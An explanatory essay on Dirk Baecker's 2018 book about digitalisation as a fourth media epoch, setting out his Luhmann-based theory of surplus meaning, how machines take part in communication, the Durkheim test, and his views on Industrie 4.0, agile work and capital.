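# Dirk Baecker's "4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt" (2018): what the computer leaves to society

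## What is the book about, and what does "4.0" count?

Dirk Baecker's *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0, or the gap the computer leaves") is a book of sociological theory published by the German publisher Merve in 2018. It is about digitalisation, the translation of continuous, analogue states of affairs into discrete data that machines can store and compute, and about what society does with this. The "4.0" refers to electronic media, above all networked computers, which Baecker treats as the fourth great medium of human history after speech, writing and print. In Industrie 4.0, the German industrial policy programme, the number instead refers to networked production as the fourth industrial revolution.

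Baecker, born in 1955, wrote his doctorate at the University of Bielefeld with Niklas Luhmann, the sociologist whose systems theory describes society as a system of communications. He also completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, there, and has since held chairs at Witten/Herdecke and at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen.

The book is a small-format paperback of 272 pages. Baecker divides it into 26 numbered chapters, most six to twelve pages long, and six excursuses. The first five chapters cover general topics such as communication with machines, complexity and time. Nearly every later chapter covers one area of life, such as politics, consumption, art, science, religion, love, law, sport, death, health or architecture. A two-page working definition of digitalisation begins on page 59, and the book ends with a tabular overview on page 269.

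According to the publisher's description, the book starts from a disagreement about modernity, whose project was to include the whole population in politics, law, the economy, education and culture. Some people hope that digitalisation will continue this project by giving everyone access to every area of society. Others fear that it will end the project in a perverse way, because everyone would still take part, but only because systems register them, and individual decisions would no longer play a part. Baecker says his book cannot decide the question. He wants to bring one variable, society, into sharper focus than the debate usually does.

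He bases this on a point of grammar. In the phrase "the digitalisation of society", society can be the subject that digitalises or the object that is digitalised, and Baecker wants both readings at once. Anyone who wants to know what happens to society while it changes itself then needs an idea of what a society is, though it is tempting to skip that discussion and ask only which technologies work. These formulations seem to be Baecker's own and not just publisher's copy. The Frankfurt sociologist Thomas Scheffer (2020), in *Mustern oder netzwerken?*, quotes the description's sentence listing the three earlier epochs from page 10 of the book. The grammatical point also returns in the preface to Baecker's later book *Digitalisierung* (2026).

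### Communication in Luhmann's sense

For Luhmann, a society consists of communications, a word he used more narrowly than in its everyday sense of transferring a message from one person to another. In his definition, a communication occurs when three selections coincide. The first is information, the content selected from everything somebody could have mentioned. The second is utterance, the act of conveying that content at a particular moment and in a particular tone. The third is understanding, in which somebody else distinguishes the information from the utterance and goes on from there.

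Suppose a dinner guest remarks that it is late. The host can take this as a fact about the time or as a wish to go home, and the evening continues from the host's reading, whatever the guest meant. In *Eine neue Kunst für eine neue Gesellschaft?*, an essay on Baecker's theses about art, Plönges writes more generally that communication is completed in understanding, and that nobody can guarantee the other side will take an utterance as the information intended.

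Nobody can therefore reduce a communication to the thoughts of the people involved. *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, a conference paper Baecker wrote after the 2018 book, uses speech as an example. A spoken sentence cannot determine what a listening consciousness thinks. Its sounds and meanings "irritate" the consciousness, in the terms of systems theory, and the consciousness makes its own sense of them. Luhmann uses the term "structural coupling" for a lasting link through which one system can irritate another without determining what it does. Language is such a link between communication and consciousness.

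Baecker gives media such weight because he defines society as consisting of communications rather than people. Under this definition, a new medium is more than a tool that people use, because changing who can reach whom and how they can answer changes what society is made of.

### What a new medium does

The theory of media epochs builds on this. Baecker set it out most fully in the essay collection *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft* ("Studies on the next society", 2007).

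A new medium makes more communication possible than a society can at first handle. Luhmann calls this excess *Überschusssinn*, or surplus meaning. Existing institutions developed around an older medium and have no routine for the new possibilities. Unless they change, the new medium stays confined to marginal uses.

Where they do change, Baecker looks for a structural form and a cultural form. In *Stadtluft macht frei*, his 2009 essay on the city, he defines the *structural form* of a society as the arrangement that makes the spread of communication, which the medium allows technically, work socially as well. The *cultural form* is a way of dealing selectively with the surplus, so that people can ignore most of what they could take up without closing off the possibilities of the medium. Similarly, a telephone directory makes it possible to ring anyone in town, and a habit of ringing only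 for certain reasons makes this bearable.

Economists, by contrast, usually say that a new medium makes communication cheaper. Baecker mentions this view in the 2009 essay but sets it aside. He was still using the contrast in June 2026, on a slide of his keynote *Der Durkheim-Test*, which compares the economist, who sees lower transaction costs as a solution, with the sociologist, who sees surplus meaning as a problem.

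The scheme for all four epochs looks like this:

| Medium | Structural form | Surplus meaning | Cultural form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Speech | Tribe | Surplus of reference | Boundary |
| 2.0 Writing | Stratum | Surplus of symbols | Telos (end, purpose) |
| 3.0 Print | Functional differentiation | Surplus of critique | Restless equilibrium |
| 4.0 Electronic media, networked computers | Network | Surplus of control | Complexity |

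In this compact form, the cells come from *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft*, a teaching diagram that cites Baecker's books of 2007 and 2018. His own texts confirm most of them, some better than others. The surpluses of symbols, critique and control are in the 2007 book, as are telos and equilibrium. For the first row, that book has tribal society and the shaman's "boundary magic", which fits the cell "boundary", but "surplus of reference" comes from the diagram. In the conference paper, Baecker uses a similar expression of Luhmann's, a surplus of references that meaning carries with it, but he applies it to print society and its successor. The last cell needs more discussion, but the print row should be explained first because it shows what a cultural form is supposed to achieve.

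### The print row, step by step

Before print, people in literate societies had learned to cope with writing by asking about purposes. Baecker credits Aristotle with the idea that one can test any offer of meaning by asking what end it serves and what means it uses. The test was useful partly because it let people reject offers that failed it, including magic, which had been one of the main ways people oriented themselves in the world.

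Then printers began to copy texts by the thousand. Baecker is interested in how this made the copies comparable, a side effect that he says nobody had expected. A reader could lay books, court judgments, pamphlets, banknotes or scientific articles side by side and draw conclusions that had occurred to none of their authors. Leibniz even hoped to calculate such conclusions. The surplus of critique arises because readers who compare texts with each other and with reality notice mistakes that need correcting, and each correction adds another text to compare.

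The question of purpose could not contain this, because society had become too restless for it. The question survived inside organisations, where people still justify decisions by ends and means. A social structure ordered by subject matter replaced the old order of rank, as if, Baecker writes, the library with its subject shelves had become the measure of all things. Sociologists call this functional differentiation. Politics, the economy, science, religion and art each follow their own criteria, and each checks whether a decision, an investment or a hypothesis leaves room for further ones.

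Baecker turns to Descartes for the cultural form. He reads "I think, therefore I am" as advice for restless times, when people should relate whatever happens to them to themselves, accept that it makes them who they are for the moment, and expect something else to follow. Stability then lies in continued movement, which is the restless equilibrium in the table. Baecker adds that people came to call this restlessness freedom.

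This is very cursory history that relies heavily on one philosopher per epoch, and Baecker concedes that Aristotle and Descartes were working on other problems when they had these ideas. But the row includes what the theory requires, which is a definite new possibility (comparison), an old routine that breaks down, and a new one that lets people carry on.

### The same steps for computers

In 2007 Baecker located the new possibility this time in communications "of which we do not know who produced them, where and how". Readers see figures and texts on a screen without reliable information about their source or intention, and can only decide whether they can do something with them here and now. Asking about purposes does not help much if nobody can say whose purposes they are, and comparing texts critically is harder without knowing what they are texts of. The passage describes company servers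 and the early web, but it has aged fairly well.

The surplus in this row is a surplus of control, in the sense of the German *Kontrolle*, which covers checking as well as steering. There are more possibilities for both than anyone can use. In the conference paper, Baecker ties this surplus to the registers and protocols of electronic media. A delivery firm's computers, for example, log where every van is at every second, and any deviation from the plan could be a reason to step in. No dispatcher can act on every deviation, the drivers may be tracking the dispatcher's promises on their own phones, and the customers are watching both.

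For the structural form the table has the network. In 2007 Baecker described the coming society as a population of "control projects" that complement and thwart one another and fit neither a hierarchy of rank nor an order by subject. By 2011, as Plönges reports, he had made it a thesis that the network replaces functional differentiation as the structural form. Scheffer finds the same idea in Baecker's account of digitalisation: people make and drop connections all the time, and the resulting networks run across the old borders between politics, law or the economy. (Armin Nassehi, another sociologist in Luhmann's tradition, thinks that digitalisation sharpens the modern order instead.)

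The cultural form is the least certain entry in the table. It is a conjecture, which the table's clean layout hides, and Baecker has changed his mind about it, or at least his wording. In 2007 he wrote that nobody knew whether society had developed the new cultural form yet. The most promising candidate then was the mathematician George Spencer-Brown's idea of "form", a distinction with one side that marks something definite and another that carries along everything left indefinite. The teaching diagram lists complexity instead, so that entry presumably comes from the 2018 book. The later conference paper has a "fleeting form of structural coupling". In 2023 Baecker argued for complexity by name, though in his talk *Zum Umgang mit Komplexität in der Systemtheorie* he called it only "one of the best candidates".

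Baecker models his definition of complexity on complex numbers. A complex number has a real and an imaginary part, which mathematicians plot on perpendicular axes because neither converts into the other. A complex unity likewise consists of at least two elements that cannot be translated into or reduced to one another. Language is his example again, since it needs both communication and consciousness and neither determines it. A human being is also complex, since body, consciousness and communication compete, support each other, conflict, and coordinate only temporarily.

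Baecker explains most clearly in the conference paper how this would help people deal with too much control. Anyone who wants to control a complex thing has to reduce it to something calculable. People can counter this by increasing the complexity, so that what escapes calculation grows along with what can be calculated. Baecker sees a precedent in modern individuals, who responded to political and economic control by becoming harder to see through and to predict. He also cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for the principle that only complexity can deal with complexity.

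The answer is suggestive, but complexity does a different job from the earlier cultural forms. People could use telos as a test that some things failed, and with critique and correction they at least knew what to do next. A cultural form is supposed to reduce a surplus. In the 2023 talk, however, complexity is a heuristic that grants "every conceivable leeway" in combining body, consciousness and communication, and it is hard to see what a person who accepts it may now ignore. Baecker partly answers this in the conference paper, where he writes that the coupling reduces and increases complexity in a single act, but he gives no everyday routine comparable to laying two books side by side. It may be too early to ask for one, since he points out that people understood what writing and print had done to them only centuries later.

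### Where the ideas come from

Baecker acknowledges that he takes his central thesis from a few pages of Luhmann's late main work, *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997). He calls them one of the most speculative passages in the book. Luhmann's idea was that society survived the introduction of writing, print and the computer only because it found cultural forms for the surplus meaning they produced. Luhmann also had money, power, truth and love in mind as sources of surplus, but he worked the idea out only for the media that spread communication, and Baecker does the same.

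Baecker takes the habit of looking past a medium's content from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. The 2026 keynote quotes McLuhan's definition of a medium's message as the change of "scale or pace or pattern" that it brings into human affairs. McLuhan also gives a reason for drawing the line where Baecker does. Electronic media work almost instantaneously, and *Digitalisierung* cites this as what, for McLuhan, marks the break with print society.

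The phrase "next society" comes from the management writer Peter Drucker, who used it as the title of a survey in *The Economist* in November 2001. He meant the society that begins to respond to the computer. Baecker keeps that meaning and adds that "next" may fit a society in which people can only look for the next step, take it, and see from there how things stand, much as he thinks "modern" fitted a society in which every state of affairs was a passing mode among others.

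Baecker's own contribution is to pair each cultural form with a structural form and to try the scheme out on particular institutions. In the 2007 essays he did this for the theatre, architecture, work, organisations, the university, images and the family. He calls these "one-time inventions", meaning institutions that every society has but that each builds differently. The term is also the title of an excursus in the 2018 book. He acknowledged that one can dispute whether speech is a medium for spreading communication at all, whether film, the telephone and television matter less than the computer, and whether a whole society has just one structural and one cultural form. Because the scheme covers some four million years, he expected it to fall short of careful history, and in 2009 he called it "roughly carved" and defended it as a heuristic.

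Baecker's epochs do not replace each other as software versions do, so the numbering in the 2018 title could mislead. People still talk, write letters and read print, and each of these is as demanding as ever. The old cultural forms therefore remain in use and collide. Baecker explains fundamentalism in this way, as the attempt to apply an ancient idea, that everything has its proper place, to a world that no longer fits it.

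The 2018 book covers many more areas of life than the 2007 essays, and its fourth epoch is wider. In 2007 the fourth medium was the computer, and it was unclear where film and television fit. By 2018 it was "electronic and digital media", which includes television and so weakens one of the objections, but also moves the start of the epoch back and makes it harder to date. The 2007 preface had already set the computer apart from the other media by claiming that a machine with a memory was beginning to take part in communication, as only people had done before.

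## How do machines take part in communication, and what gap do they leave?

Baecker thinks that networked computers contribute to communication, whereas a telephone only transmits what its users say. Much of his account of the fourth epoch depends on this claim. He separates digitalisation as a social and cultural process from the technical process, and in 2017 he defined the former as the rapidly growing participation of "intelligent" machines in communication (quoted in Dickel 2022, *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen*). By "intelligent" he means that other participants perceive intelligence in the machines and ascribe it to them. They do so because they can hardly link what goes into the machine to what comes out, let alone as cause and effect.

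Luhmann deliberately left a place open in his theory for computers and their possible couplings with communication and consciousness. Hippe's *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* (2024) starts from that place, and Baecker wants to fill it. In *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, an essay from his years at Zeppelin University, Baecker had already questioned one of modern society's "most cherished ideas", that only humans qualify for communication. He writes that modern people drove spirits, gods, devils, animals and plants out of communication. On this view, the restriction to humans is a fairly recent rule, and computers make it harder to maintain.

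### Trivial and non-trivial machines

The machines in the 2017 definition resemble what the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called non-trivial machines. A vending machine is trivial in his sense because its output depends only on its input. Whoever pays and presses button 4 gets a chocolate bar every time, unless the machine is empty or broken.

In a non-trivial machine the output also depends on an inner state, which the inputs change. An example is a box with two buttons, A and B, and two lamps. In its first state A lights the red lamp and B the green one. In its second state the colours are swapped, and every press of B also switches the state. Somebody who presses A, A, B, A sees red, red, green, green, and cannot see why the effect of A has changed.

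A patient user could work out the wiring of a box this small, but the number of possible wirings grows very quickly with the number of inner states. Without an inner state, there are four ways to connect two buttons to two lamps. With two states there are 256, because each of the four combinations of state and button can light either lamp and lead to either state, which makes four possibilities per combination. With ten states there are 20 combinations with 20 possibilities each, or about 10^26 wirings.

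The box has no will, and nothing in it happens by chance. An engineer with the wiring diagram could predict every lamp, so the box is unpredictable only to someone pressing the buttons without the diagram. Engineers working on present-day AI can't predict its behavior much better than that person can predict the lamps. In his 2026 keynote, Baecker lists opaque algorithms, learning data and unreliable machines under the heading "the laboratory accident of AI", which he credits to Athanasios Karafillidis.

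Dickel reports that the sociologist Elena Esposito used the same idea in 1993 to treat people and computers on the same terms, since both process information and neither is trivial. This is useful for comparing them, but it is too broad, since the weather is also hard to predict but does not take part in communication. The 2017 definition therefore also requires that communication link "subjectively" wilful actors, which Baecker glosses as sufficiently complex units. He does not say there how much complexity is sufficient, so whether something counts as a participant depends mostly on what the others ascribe to it.

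### Does the machine communicate, or do users only treat it as if it did?

Esposito argues in *Artificial Communication?* (2017) that a theory of algorithms should start from communication rather than intelligence. This requires a concept of communication that does not depend on anyone's psychological processes, so that it also covers non-human partners. Luhmann's concept suits her purpose because it locates understanding in how someone follows up on an utterance.

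Suppose a route planner directs a driver off the motorway. The driver takes the detour as a sign of a traffic jam and turns off, whether or not anything in the phone knows what a traffic jam is. There is information here, and understanding in Luhmann's sense. The utterance is harder to find, since the driver would have to say whether the warning comes from the company, the program, or the thousands of other drivers whose phones supplied their positions. According to Dickel, Luhmann thought that the distinction between utterance and understanding, which print had spread everywhere, would become hard to identify in digital media.

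When two people talk, each could act otherwise, and each knows this about the other. Systems theorists call this double contingency. Esposito uses the term *virtual* double contingency for dealings with algorithms and counts it as artificial communication. Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation*, denies that it is a form of communication.

Baecker is closer to the sceptics than his 2017 definition suggests. In the conference paper, he writes that the contingency of digital objects such as apps, profiles or database entries is at most virtual. Users take advantage of not being able to see into these objects and ascribe to them an ability to choose. They also have to keep adding contributions to them, which provide the meaning the objects supposedly had all along. But in the same paper he finds it hard to deny digital objects a social mode of existence, because they are so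 deeply embedded in dealings with people.

These positions are compatible if "participation" means only that the route planner alters what people do and say next, and that others have to take it into account. People also ascribe meaning to each other's words, since they cannot see into each other's minds, and a dinner guest's remark about the hour means whatever the host makes of it. The objection that users merely treat the program *as if* it communicated therefore has less force in Luhmann's theory than it would elsewhere. Whether the program selects what to convey, as the guest does, is a further question, and Baecker's answer in the paper is "not yet".

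### The wording of the title

"Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt" is nearly the same as *Die Lücke, die der Teufel läßt* ("The gap the devil leaves"), a 2003 book of stories by the writer and film-maker Alexander Kluge, with "computer" in place of "devil". The two men know each other's work. Baecker (2023), *Schriftenverzeichnis* ("List of publications"), includes a book he wrote with Kluge, *Vom Nutzen ungelöster Probleme* ("On the use of unsolved problems"), which Merve also published in 2003. The echo is probably deliberate, although none of this proves it. If it is, "gap" would suggest room that a great power leaves to others, more than a fault that engineers have yet to repair.

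Judging by its table of contents, Baecker's 2018 book takes up the subject in its opening chapter, on communication with machines, and soon after in an excursus on the "sociology of technopoiesis". The word "technopoiesis" recalls autopoiesis, the systems theorists' term for systems that produce themselves. The last chapter is titled "NP, der Witz der Intelligenz", where *Witz* can mean a joke, wit, or the point of a thing.

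In computer science, NP is roughly the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, however long it may take to find one. Universität Mainz's *Die Klasse NP* uses the example of the discrete logarithm, such as finding which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Trying the powers in turn leads to the third, since 27 is 21 plus 6. With very long numbers this search becomes hopeless, but one can still check a candidate quickly. The definition does not depend on where the candidate comes from.

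Baecker's heading does not commit him to the reading of the gap that this suggests, in which the computer checks and a person has the idea. That reading would be a weak theory, because the definition does not reserve the guess for people, and so the gap would not be left to anyone in particular. People are not known to be good at guessing discrete logarithms, and a program can propose candidates too.

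### Why a list of human abilities does not work

A more obvious approach is to look for things that people can do and machines cannot, and Baecker's next book seems at first to take it. According to the description of his 2019 essay collection, *Intelligenz, künstlich und komplex*, machine intelligence at first seemed an insult to the human mind because machines surpassed people in some respects. Attention has since moved to how the two differ in kind. The competition has also made people study their own cognition more critically, which they need to do because no consciousness knows what is going on in its own brain. In his lecture *Digitalisation and the next society*, Baecker (2019) likewise promised a more precise picture of human and social intelligence as the condition for responding sensibly to AI.

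Even a more precise picture does not produce a list of human abilities that machines cannot copy. In *Digitalisierung* (2026), Baecker calls the long-dominant habit of comparing computers with human intelligence misleading. He argues that machines can copy even intuition, hesitation and reflection, which look peculiarly human, as soon as somebody has formulated and formalised each of them exactly enough.

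An item on the list has to be precise to serve as a criterion, but that precision also makes it possible to copy. Somebody might define hesitation, for example, as putting off a decision while the two best options score almost the same. A programmer can build that in an afternoon. A critic may reply that real hesitation is something else, perhaps a sense that the options themselves are wrong. The programmer can use that as the next specification if the critic can say exactly what it involves; otherwise, nobody can use hesitation to tell people and machines apart.

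The argument depends on somebody being able to formalise the ability, and a defender of human intuition could object that nobody ever will. This objection was stronger when programmers had to write every rule by hand. Neural networks learn regularities from examples, including many that no one has put into words, so even an ability that resists formalisation could come off the list. Baecker holds that this kind of learning matches no known form of intelligence, and he adopts the expression "alien intelligence" for it.

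Baecker also questions the human side of the comparison between machine and human intelligence. Brains make predictions too, although statistical prediction is often described as the only thing machines can do, and social behavior requires people to constantly tell the expected from the surprising. When researchers tried to measure machines against human intelligence, it also turned out to be of several kinds. Baecker mentions the imagination of consciousness, the brain's matching of impressions with memory, emotional reactions to disappointed expectations, the social skill of judging a situation, and the bodily knowledge of the stomach and fingertips. It is unclear which of these machines should be measured against.

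### Machines that follow the beat of their environment

In the conference paper, which came between these two books, Baecker looks for the difference in how a system relates to its surroundings. Organisms, minds and social systems are operationally closed. A thought follows other thoughts, and a payment follows other payments. Outside events can only irritate these systems, as a spoken sentence does its listener.

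Baecker writes that AI still lets the environment control the system directly. Programmers can put any distance between an "if" and a "then", and learning machines can enrich that distance with statistics, but the environment still sets the pace of both. He does not think this direct control provides safety, although it appears to. It reduces the environment to what is unambiguous and the system to cause and effect, which makes digitalisation a matter of trivialisation.

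Closure is a better candidate for the gap than intuition, because it concerns how a system works rather than how well it performs. It also explains why Baecker could call the choices of digital objects virtual. But he treats the lack of closure as temporary, saying that technical systems have "some catching up" to do and could learn closure from social and living ones. It is hard to say when they would have caught up. A program that writes a plan, reads it back and revises it is already responding partly to itself, though a person starts and stops it. Systems theorists usually treat closure as something a system either has or lacks, and Baecker's paper has no test for the cases in between.

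### The Durkheim test

A machine passes the Turing test if people mistake its answers for a human being's. Baecker adopts a different test, which the sociologist Susan Leigh Star proposed in a 1989 paper on distributed artificial intelligence and named after Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. On the slide that gives his Leipzig keynote its title, Baecker puts the question as whether the machine is intelligent enough to fit into social communities. In *Digitalisierung*, he writes that it must be able to find its way *cooperatively* into social systems of interaction, including those with people.

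Suppose a hospital ward starts using a program to write its shift-change notes. The program passes the Turing test if the nurses cannot tell its notes from a colleague's. To pass the Durkheim test, it would have to leave out what everyone knows, flag what the night shift worries about, and accept a correction from the right person. It could do this even if the nurses knew it was a program. A program could also pass the Turing test and still make the ward unworkable.

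Baecker supports this change of test with Luhmann's conjecture that AI developers might find consciousness easier to achieve than social behaviour. He adds that thinking fast does not by itself enable a machine to take part in open communication. His example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program, which coped only because it answered every statement with a seemingly empathetic question.

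ELIZA is an old example and does not help the argument much. Today's chatbots can converse openly on almost any subject without ELIZA's trick, though no one has shown that any of them is conscious. If Luhmann meant conversation by social behaviour, his order looks wrong. Baecker can reply that talking fluently with one person differs from finding a place on a ward, where several people have obligations to each other that the program does not share. This distinction is fair, and it is also the reason for preferring Durkheim to Turing.

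As an account of the gap, though, the Durkheim test has two problems. First, it sets no standard for passing. A dishwasher fits into a household very well, but most people would want more than that from an intelligent machine. Second, a machine might pass. The argument about hesitation also applies to social rules, since a developer who can state when one ought to interrupt a nurse can program that rule, and a network may learn it from examples. If the gap consisted in failing the test, it could close as machines passed on one ward after another.

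### A gap between people, machines and what they do next

The 2026 book makes the stronger claim that nobody can compute society, and this claim does not depend on machines lacking skill. When a state of affairs becomes data, it loses the context that gave it a concrete meaning. Baecker describes data as chance events brought to a standstill for a moment. In the next moment they form new connections with other data, and people are already responding to the result.

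A route planner, for example, finds a quiet side street and sends several hundred drivers there, so the street is no longer quiet. The residents complain, the council puts up a barrier, and some drivers learn to distrust the advice. Better software can account for these reactions in its next forecast, but the residents, council and drivers can then respond to that forecast too.

The title of Baecker's 2026 book has a black line through the word *Digitalisierung*. In the publisher's English description, Suhrkamp's *Digitalisation* (2026), the line stands for society, "the spanner in the works". The line is visible but not legible, and refers to a reality that runs alongside all digitalisation and resists it. This is perhaps the closest Baecker's later work comes to depicting the gap from his 2018 book, although the description does not make the connection.

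A gap of this sort is more durable than a list of abilities that machines lack, because the list gets shorter each time somebody formalises one of them. Formalising a social rule creates a new fact that people can follow, exploit or ignore. For example, once a program can determine when to interrupt a nurse, the nurses know this and may begin to leave the interrupting to it.

The size of the gap is a separate question. Baecker cites a finding that a person's earlier behaviour and current contacts are enough to predict about 40% of the variance in that person's behaviour. He uses it to show how badly people's picture of themselves as wilful and self-aware fits the data. But the finding also limits how strongly one can claim that "nobody can compute society". The other 60% may come from the restless responses he describes, or partly from factors on which nobody has collected data yet. Baecker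 says that his own calculus of such situations is a demonstration of society's incalculability, not a proof. It is hard to see what would refute the claim, since he can count every successful forecast as one more thing for people to respond to.

Unlike the gap that the list promised, the relational gap does not belong to human beings in particular, because machines that take part in communication also help produce the incalculable situations. It also does not mark any skill as safe. The work that the computer leaves for translators, for example, can change with what clients, colleagues and programs come to expect of each other.

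## What does the book say about work and organisations, and how does it relate to Industrie 4.0?

When Baecker's book came out in 2018, most Germans would have connected "4.0" with factories. German industry and its engineering scientists had launched the term "Industrie 4.0" in 2011 at the Hannover Fair, a large industrial trade show. *Die Chancen von Industrie 4.0*, a paper from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to the German Green party, calls the term a brand for the next stage of the industrial revolution.

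Industrie 4.0 stands for networked production, in which machines, workpieces, warehouses and suppliers exchange data and adjust to one another. A joinery could make a single door to a customer's measurements without anybody refitting the line, because the data in the order would set the saws and drills. When acatech, the German academy of engineering, published its recommendations in 2013, one of the aims was to make one-off items at a profit.

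The promoters of Industrie 4.0 count it as the fourth industrial revolution. Fuchs (2018), whose Marxist critique *Industrie 4.0* calls the programme "the digital German ideology", lists the earlier three as water and steam power, electrical energy and computerisation. The promoters numbered those three in retrospect, but they numbered the fourth when it had hardly begun.

| No. | Industrie 4.0: ways of producing | Baecker: ways of communicating |
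|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water and steam power | Speech |
| 2 | Electrical energy | Writing |
| 3 | Computerisation | Print |
| 4 | Networked production | Electronic media, networked computers |

The industrial revolutions and Baecker's media epochs do not coincide. Steam power marks the first industrial revolution but falls in Baecker's third epoch, the age of print. The computer marks the third industrial revolution and Baecker's fourth epoch, so a factory that moves from the third industrial revolution to the fourth stays within the same media epoch. A company can buy the networked machines of the fourth industrial revolution, and a ministry can subsidise them, but nobody can bring about a media epoch at will.

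Baecker's four epochs already appear in his essays of 2007, before the slogan "Industrie 4.0" existed. He later adopted the fashionable "4.0" label for this older idea. His publications include "Konsum 4.0" (2015), "Partizipation 4.0" (2016), "Soziologie 4.0" (2020) and "Bürger 4.0" ("Citizen 4.0", 2022), from years in which Germans were attaching the number to pharmacies, churches and love. A reader who expects the book to be about smart factories has some reason to feel misled. But the book and Industrie 4.0 both deal with how people organise work once computers connect everyone involved.

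### What agile work is

Chapter 14 is titled "Agiles Misstrauen und organisierte Arbeit" ("Agile mistrust and organised work"). Baecker explains what he means by agility in two essays, one published before the book and one after, and this section takes its argument from those essays rather than from the chapter. The earlier essay is Baecker (2017), in *Agilität in der Hochschule* ("Agility in the university"). The later one, on the norms of agile management, appeared in Beck and Meder's *Jenseits des Staates* (2021), a collection about rules made outside the state.

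Agile work began among software developers who had had bad experiences with the "waterfall method". A team would win an order, develop the product according to standard engineering practice, and deliver everything at once. The two sides would discover only then that the customer had understood the specifications differently, or that a solution failed in daily use because the developers had misunderstood how the staff worked. Baecker cites a Swiss trade article from 2009, according to which just over 10% of IT projects failed at this stage. He suspects the true figure is much higher, because companies have little interest in advertising the money they wasted.

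A group of developers answered with the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* in 2001. Under their principles, a team delivers working software every few weeks or months, and the customer takes part throughout. In Scrum, the best-known version, these rounds are called sprints. Suppose a public library orders a new lending system. After three weeks, an agile team might let the librarians try a version that only records loans and returns. The librarians then notice that they inspect returned books for damage before checking them in, which nobody had mentioned because everyone at the library knew it.

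Customers have to work too, since many find out what they want only when they have something to reject. Baecker therefore says that producer and customer determine the product together. He compares this to how architects, therapists and lawyers have long worked out what the problem is by dealing with the situation and the client, instead of applying a general rule to a case.

Baecker expects agile work to require a high degree of organisation and to place extreme demands on team leaders, who have to balance speed with pauses, and concentration on the work with attention to the client. He therefore does not share the usual enthusiasm about agility setting people free, and he sees creativity and innovation as by-products at best. He does like the Agile Manifesto's maxim of simplicity, the art of "maximizing the amount of work not done". He argues that organisations tend to find their own work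 and care less about solving problems than about a steady supply of problems they know how to solve. A team that does only what the client needs at the moment breaks this habit.

The 2017 essay does not mention mistrust, but the procedure it describes requires very little trust in the ordinary sense, because the client inspects the work every few weeks and nobody has to rely on a promise about the finished product. This may be the mistrust in the chapter's title, but that is a guess.

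### What happens to hierarchy

Baecker thinks that hierarchy and bureaucracy persist in agile firms but change their form. The main distinction shifts from above and below, as in a conventional firm, to inside and outside. There is still a ranking, because the team inside works on orders that come from outside. Procedures also remain formal and tightly timed, but they connect a team first with its customers and suppliers, and only then with the staff and money inside the firm. In the essay for Beck and Meder, he therefore prefers "agile bureaucracy" to "post-bureaucratic", the usual term.

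He takes the model for this from Herbert A. Simon, the American organisation theorist, who described complex systems as boxes within boxes. The parts of one box deal with each other more often than with parts of other boxes, so a box can keep working when the larger system around it fails. Baecker adds that "heterarchy" would be a better word than Simon's "hierarchy". In a heterarchy, A can lead B and B can lead C while C leads A, and people keep renegotiating who leads, in which respect and for how long. At the library, the developers might lead on data security, the librarians on how lending works, and the city's finance office on when to stop.

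Hierarchy used to assure everyone that an organisation was in order, even when the people in it went about their work quite differently. According to Baecker, electronic media and digital devices now provide this assurance by connecting people, so they can replace hierarchy and make room for projects. This is the network from his table of media epochs, at the scale of a single organisation.

Baecker's example is the university, which he thinks has always been agile. Professors never fitted well into a chain of command. They answered to colleagues elsewhere in their discipline, or to the professions for which they trained students, and faculties were only loosely connected. Academic knowledge never matched the world's problems one to one, so each case needed fresh work. He expects that with digitalisation the university will become a platform that is both technical infrastructure and social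 organisation, where projects compete and prove themselves.

The example is also a little too convenient. Most professors in Germany are civil servants who are hard to dismiss, which gives them a freedom that a programmer on a temporary contract lacks. Baecker concedes that hierarchy did function within chairs, institutes and laboratories, where it led to the exploitation of junior researchers. He also gives the university's leadership the task of deciding what counts as "outside", when the university has to respond to applicants, the state of research and the supervising ministry. Whoever makes this decision has considerable power over everyone inside, so the distinction between above and below may survive in it even where teams organise themselves.

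Baecker is clear that agile methods don't suit every company. Companies with standardised products, which have little need to work closely with customers, also told their staff to be agile. This caused a lot of frustration and, he thinks, made many organisations more resistant to new ideas in general. Industrie 4.0 could change which companies agile methods suit. If networked machines make one-off products affordable, a manufacturer of standard doors may have to start asking customers what they want, and would then have a use for agile methods.

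Both essays are based mainly on management and organisation theory, and testing their claims would take observation in a factory. In 2021 Baecker and Uwe Elsholz edited a book on this subject, *Parallele Welten der Digitalisierung im Betrieb* ("Parallel worlds of digitalisation in the company"). Baecker wrote more than 100 pages of it, including chapters on working at the computer and on agility at interfaces. A second volume, *Post-digitales Management*, about work at the interfaces of a production organisation, was in press in 2023. These studies are more likely than the essays to offer evidence on whether shop floors behave as he says.

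### Open accounts

The book's chapter on the economy is called "Bewirtschaftung durch Kapitalisierung" (roughly "management through capitalisation"). A year later Baecker published an essay on the same subject, "Kapital, digital", in Schnell and Dunger's *Digitalisierung der Lebenswelt* ("Digitalisation of Everyday Life"). In it he argues that digitalisation offers a chance to overcome capitalism by capitalism's own means, namely double-entry bookkeeping.

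A merchant who keeps double-entry books records every transaction twice. If she buys wool for 100 florins, she records the wool as a debtor for 100 and the cash box as a creditor for 100. The wool "owes" her the money because she has yet to earn it back by selling the cloth. Baecker draws attention to the restlessness this creates. Each entry leaves an obligation that somebody has to follow up, so the business is never settled.

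On this view, capital is anything from which somebody expects an uncertain future income, such as a loom, an education or a circle of acquaintances. Money has been the dominant way of keeping the accounts. But people also owe each other replies, favours and attention, and digital media now log these debts, most of which used to go unrecorded. According to Baecker, such logs become balance sheets once people can enter open accounts in them, and the open accounts become capital once somebody can assert them against others, or against themselves.

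Baecker's simplest example is a person who starts counting her steps. She first compares today with yesterday, then feels she ought to improve, and finally owes herself something. A post on a social platform and the "ping" of an incoming e-mail work in a similar way. The control surplus is easy to recognise here because anyone with a phone has many more such obligations than she could attend to.

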